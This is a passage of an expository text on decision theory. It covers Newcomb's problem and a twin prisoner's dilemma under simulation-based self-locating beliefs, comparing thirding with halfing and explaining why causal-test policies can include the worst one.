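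In their 2024 work on modified self-locating beliefs, Cooper and colleagues model an imperfect predictor as one who sometimes simulates the chooser and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box. A predictor with 80% accuracy would simulate her with probability 0.6 and toss a coin the rest of the time. One-boxing then earns 8 on average, and two-boxing earns 7.

Whether she takes one box depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is the simulation. There is always one real chooser and an average of 0.6 simulations, so a rule called *thirding* gives a probability of 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Taking one box is then better by 0.375 × 10 − 0.625 × 5 = 0.625. A rival rule, *halfing*, divides the 0.6 probability that a simulation exists equally between the simulation and the real chooser, which gives a probability of 0.3 that she is the simulation. Two-boxing then looks better by 0.5, although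 it earns less. The argument therefore relies on thirding, which is controversial among philosophers.

The argument can also justify bad policies. In an example from the 2024 paper, Dorothea plays the prisoner's dilemma described above against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

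1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies then pass the causal test:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
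|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to her, but cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in problems they can model with simulations, a policy passes exactly when the slope of the expected payoff towards each single action is zero or negative. The slope is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top, so the worst policy passes too. A learner that followed the true slope would stay at any of the three policies if it started there. A causal reasoner with these beliefs can therefore endorse the best policy, but the beliefs alone don't lead her to it.

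Simulations that sample the chooser's actions can reproduce a response exactly only if the response is a certain kind of polynomial in the probabilities of her actions. Adding more simulations can approximate other continuous responses increasingly well, and the best policies for the approximations approach the best policies for the original problem. For differentiable responses, Cooper and colleagues instead choose beliefs that match the slope of the response at the policy being evaluated. All these methods assume that anyone who mirrors the chooser makes a separate random draw for each decision.

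A predictor does not have to run simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even then the chooser should perhaps identify with the prediction, because it will match what she does. Someone who is certain that she is the real chooser can reject this suggestion, and under causal decision theory she should then still take both boxes.
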